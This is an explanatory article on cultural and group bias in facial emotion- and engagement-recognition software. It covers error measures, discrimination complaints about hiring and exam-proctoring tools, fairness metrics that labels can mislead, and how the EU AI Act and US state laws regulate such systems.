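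An error that always goes in the same direction also does more damage than a random one of the same size. Suppose the school phones a pupil's parents after alerts in five lessons in a row. With a constant error of -0.12, the pupil at 0.6 gets an alert every time. If the error varied randomly around zero between lessons, with a standard deviation of 0.12, the MSE would be the same (0.0144), but she would get an alert in only about 20% of lessons, and five in a row about 0.03% of the time.

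### Uses and complaints

There is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory than of test error. The most detailed recent complaint concerns a job interview and was made on behalf of D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who worked for the software company Intuit. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, announced that it and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had filed the complaint in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

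According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. speaks with a deaf accent and had earned annual bonuses and praise for her communication. When she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, Intuit used an automated HireVue video interview, then turned her down. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her claims that the tool left out subtitles for some spoken questions and instructions and could not accurately transcribe her speech. In an account that the ACLU of Maine published, she writes that the suggestion to "practice active listening" hurt most.

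Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in this interview. The complaint is also about speech recognition rather than faces. But the advice she received is a judgment about engagement, and anyone who expects listeners to signal attention as hearing people do could misjudge a Deaf listener, much as a model trained on European data may misjudge a Japanese one. Such cases are hard to prove, and in this one even whether software assessed her is in dispute.

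HireVue used to analyse applicants' faces. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about this to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped, saying the visual analysis added little to its predictions.

Exam proctoring provides better evidence of a group difference in real use, although the software looks for signs of cheating, not emotion. In 2022 Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues published an analysis of 357 students at an American university who had taken exams monitored by such software. The software flagged Black students and students with darker skin for an instructor's review more often than others, and it was especially likely to flag women with the darkest skin. This difference does not prove that any student was penalized.

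Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that proctoring software had trouble detecting her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so her university had to disprove it. A year later the institute accepted the university's log data as showing that the software had not disadvantaged her, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

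The clearest finding on call centres is a 2022 ruling by Hungary's data protection authority, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Budapest Bank had used AI to recognise emotion in the voices of customers and employees. The authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions, without needing to show that the software worked worse for any group. It stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinates.

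Evidence from classrooms and therapy comes mostly from research systems. Mehdizadeh and colleagues measured how well their Kuwaiti prototype classified students' faces, but not what lecturers did with the results. A therapy robot that relied on poor engagement estimates might repeat or drop an exercise at the wrong moment, but Rudovic and colleagues did not test whether any child's therapy suffered.

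None of these cases shows that emotion scores from faces have cost one group jobs, grades or treatment. The harm is inferred from audits such as Rhue's. The inference is reasonable, because a system that gives one group angrier scores must treat that group differently if anyone applies a single cut-off to everyone. But the size of the harm is unknown, and the people affected can seldom measure it. A rejected applicant usually learns only that the company chose someone else, and would need all the other applicants' scores to prove a group difference.

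### Bias that the labels hide

Even a complete set of scores would reveal only some kinds of bias, because most fairness measures treat the annotators' labels as the truth. Write $s$ for how engaged a person really is, and suppose that annotators rate people in group $g$ with a constant error $b_g$, so that the label is $y = s + b_g$. A model that has learned the labels perfectly predicts $\hat{y} = y$. Its conditional demographic disparity (CDD) between two groups is then

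$$E[\hat{y} \mid g_1, y] - E[\hat{y} \mid g_2, y] = y - y = 0$$

whatever the values of $b_g$. The model also satisfies equalized odds, and its MSE is zero for everyone.

If the annotators rate quiet listeners from one group 0.12 too low, a quiet pupil from that group whose real engagement is 0.6 gets a label of 0.48 and a score of 0.48. The school's software still reports her as disengaged, but every label-based measure now shows no bias.

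A better model that ignored the annotators' habit and predicted 0.6 would look worse, with an error of 0.12 on this pupil and a CDD showing a bias of 0.12 in favour of her group. Such labelling errors are plausible, since American and Turkish experts labelled the same Turkish students differently.

Demographic parity avoids the problem because it compares only the decisions, so the result is the same whether the fault lies in the model or in the labels. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, are similar. Employers must publish an independent audit that reports an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest share selected. The school's software gives no alert to 94% of the accurately scored pupils and 73% of the underrated ones, so the ratio would be 0.78. American regulators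 have long used a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination.

But an impact ratio cannot distinguish a biased tool from a real difference between groups. If the underrated pupils were on average 0.12 more engaged than the others, the bias and the real difference would cancel out and the ratio would be 1, even though the software underrated every one of them. The city's audits also compare sexes and racial or ethnic categories, so they can miss cultural differences within a category.

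Researchers need evidence beyond the labels to find errors in them. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same thing and predicts what it should. For engagement, researchers could ask participants how engaged they were, test what pupils remember from a lesson, or have annotators from several cultures rate the same recordings. But people may use rating scales differently, an attentive pupil may still forget the lesson, and annotators from different cultures may make the same mistake. Agreement between several checks would be more convincing than a low CDD.

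### Repair the tools, ban them or restrict them?

Developers who want to repair the tools can point out that fine-tuning on a few hours of local recordings greatly improved both the European engagement networks and the Kuwaiti classroom system. They can also argue that a ban would not stop people such as teachers and interviewers from judging faces every day, and that human judges often disagree. A developer can test software on thousands of people from each group before anyone uses it, which nobody can do with a teacher's impressions.

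The accuracy gains, however, only show closer agreement with the labels, which may be wrong. Human errors also vary more than software errors. If one teacher misjudges a pupil, five others may not, and the teacher can ask her whether she is following. If many schools buy the same software, it makes the same mistake about her in all of them.

Supporters of a ban argue that faces do not reveal feelings reliably enough in any group. Barrett and colleagues found that angry people scowl about 30% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 people are angry, and 5% of the rest scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, then 15 angry people and about 48 others would scowl. Software that labels everyone who scowls as angry would be wrong about three-quarters of them. If these rates were identical in every culture, the software would satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates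 across groups, but it would still be wrong that often. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Union's data protection bodies called in 2021 for a general prohibition on inferring emotions, with exceptions for certain health and research uses.

This argument is strongest against software that infers a named emotion from an expression. Newer systems combine face, voice and body over time, and the best engagement models reach a concordance correlation coefficient of about 0.8 on European recordings. Engagement labels are also observers' impressions, so a model can predict how involved a person looks without inferring a hidden feeling. But a school that buys such software wants to know whether a pupil is learning, and even a perfect prediction of how interested she looks to strangers would be a poor reason to call her parents.

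A second argument for a ban is that employees and pupils can rarely refuse monitoring, and software that correctly detected their boredom or resentment would intrude on them more than inaccurate software would. A sufficiently good tool would deserve to be allowed if validity were the only problem, but better data and fairer error rates cannot answer the objection that people have too little power to refuse.

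Others would allow narrow uses in which people agree to the analysis and benefit from it. In June 2022, for example, Microsoft withdrew the parts of its Face service that inferred emotion, gender, age and other attributes, but said it would keep using such features in applications for people with disabilities. One of these is Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. New customers lost access at once and existing ones had a year to stop. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and demographic groups, and privacy.

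Critics can reply that the person who agrees is often not the person on camera, as when a blind user points the app at a stranger. Cultural errors can also harm both people. If software wrongly labels a quiet Japanese colleague as bored, it misleads the autistic employee who relies on it and misrepresents the colleague. Narrow uses are easiest to defend when the user can check the output against other evidence and nobody uses that output to make decisions about the person observed.

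### The European ban at work and in education

The European Union has adopted parts of all three positions. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Recital 44, in the Act's preamble, cites serious concerns about the science, because expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations". It also cites discrimination, intrusion and the weak position of workers and students.

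The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition systems from classrooms even if they work equally well for every culture.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, are not binding but contain many examples.

| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centres | Tracking employees' emotions | Tracking customers' emotions, or training employees if the results stay away from the personnel department and don't affect their work |
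| Hiring | Emotion recognition during recruitment or probation | No example given |
| Lessons | Inferring students' interest and attention | Role-play training, for example for actors, if the results can't affect their evaluation |
| Online exams | Detecting anxiety or emotional arousal | Tracking where a student looks in order to detect cheating |
| Language apps | An app with emotion recognition that a school requires | The same app used outside an educational institution |
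| Monitoring boredom | General monitoring of employees | Monitoring where a loss of concentration is dangerous, such as work with hazardous machines |

For the systems in this field, whether the ban applies depends on whether they interpret a movement or only measure it. The European Commission counts concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that they are smiling. By the same logic, the ban would cover a program that turns nods into a score for a student's interest, but not one that only counts nods. It also excludes software that estimates emotion from written text, because text is not biometric data (data derived from a person's body or behaviour).

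The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression, but helping employees or students with autism can qualify as a medical reason.

The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers software that recognizes emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also infers how the speakers feel. It also notes that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so it is unclear whether an employer may use facial expressions to predict whether someone will resign.

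Workers who get jobs through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, should have additional protection. A separate EU directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to process data about these workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

### Other uses, and a later deadline

Emotion recognition elsewhere is legal but usually counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of high-risk uses, including software that detects angry customers on the phone, cameras that look for aggression in a concert crowd, games that measure players' excitement, and smartwatches that monitor mood, even if only the wearer sees the results. They also list police body cameras that detect an "aggressive posture". Given the findings on gestures, cultural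 errors could be especially dangerous in police use.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and, as far as the purpose requires, take account of the places and settings where people will use the system. The second duty applies to the transfer gap, since a company would have to consider whether European recordings suit a system meant for users with different habits.

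These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. A system already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

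The amendment left the ban at work and in education unchanged. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it also did not postpone the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules generally require organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

Testing for group differences often requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin. An amendment to European Union law now allows more developers and users of AI to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It explicitly does not require this of those outside the existing duties on high-risk providers, so they may choose not to test for group differences.

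European law also complicates one proposed remedy, Singh and colleagues' system, which adjusts to a face's apparent group. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans software that sorts individuals by race using biometric data such as their faces, so a product that worked out each user's group could break the law. Labelling lawfully acquired images by race is exempt, so developers could still test a system on each group separately. A provider might argue that the sorting is a minor technical part of another service, which the Act can also exempt, but would have to show that it was strictly necessary.

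### American state law

American rules cover particular uses and mostly address consent or discrimination. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and obtain their consent beforehand. A Maryland law from the same year requires employers to get an applicant's signed consent before using facial recognition to create a template of their face during an interview. Neither law requires the software to be equally accurate for every group.

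California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, come closer to addressing cultural bias. They state that automated analysis of an applicant's facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. Illinois has also prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate.

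American and European rules differ most on therapy. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The EU's ban makes an exception for medical uses.
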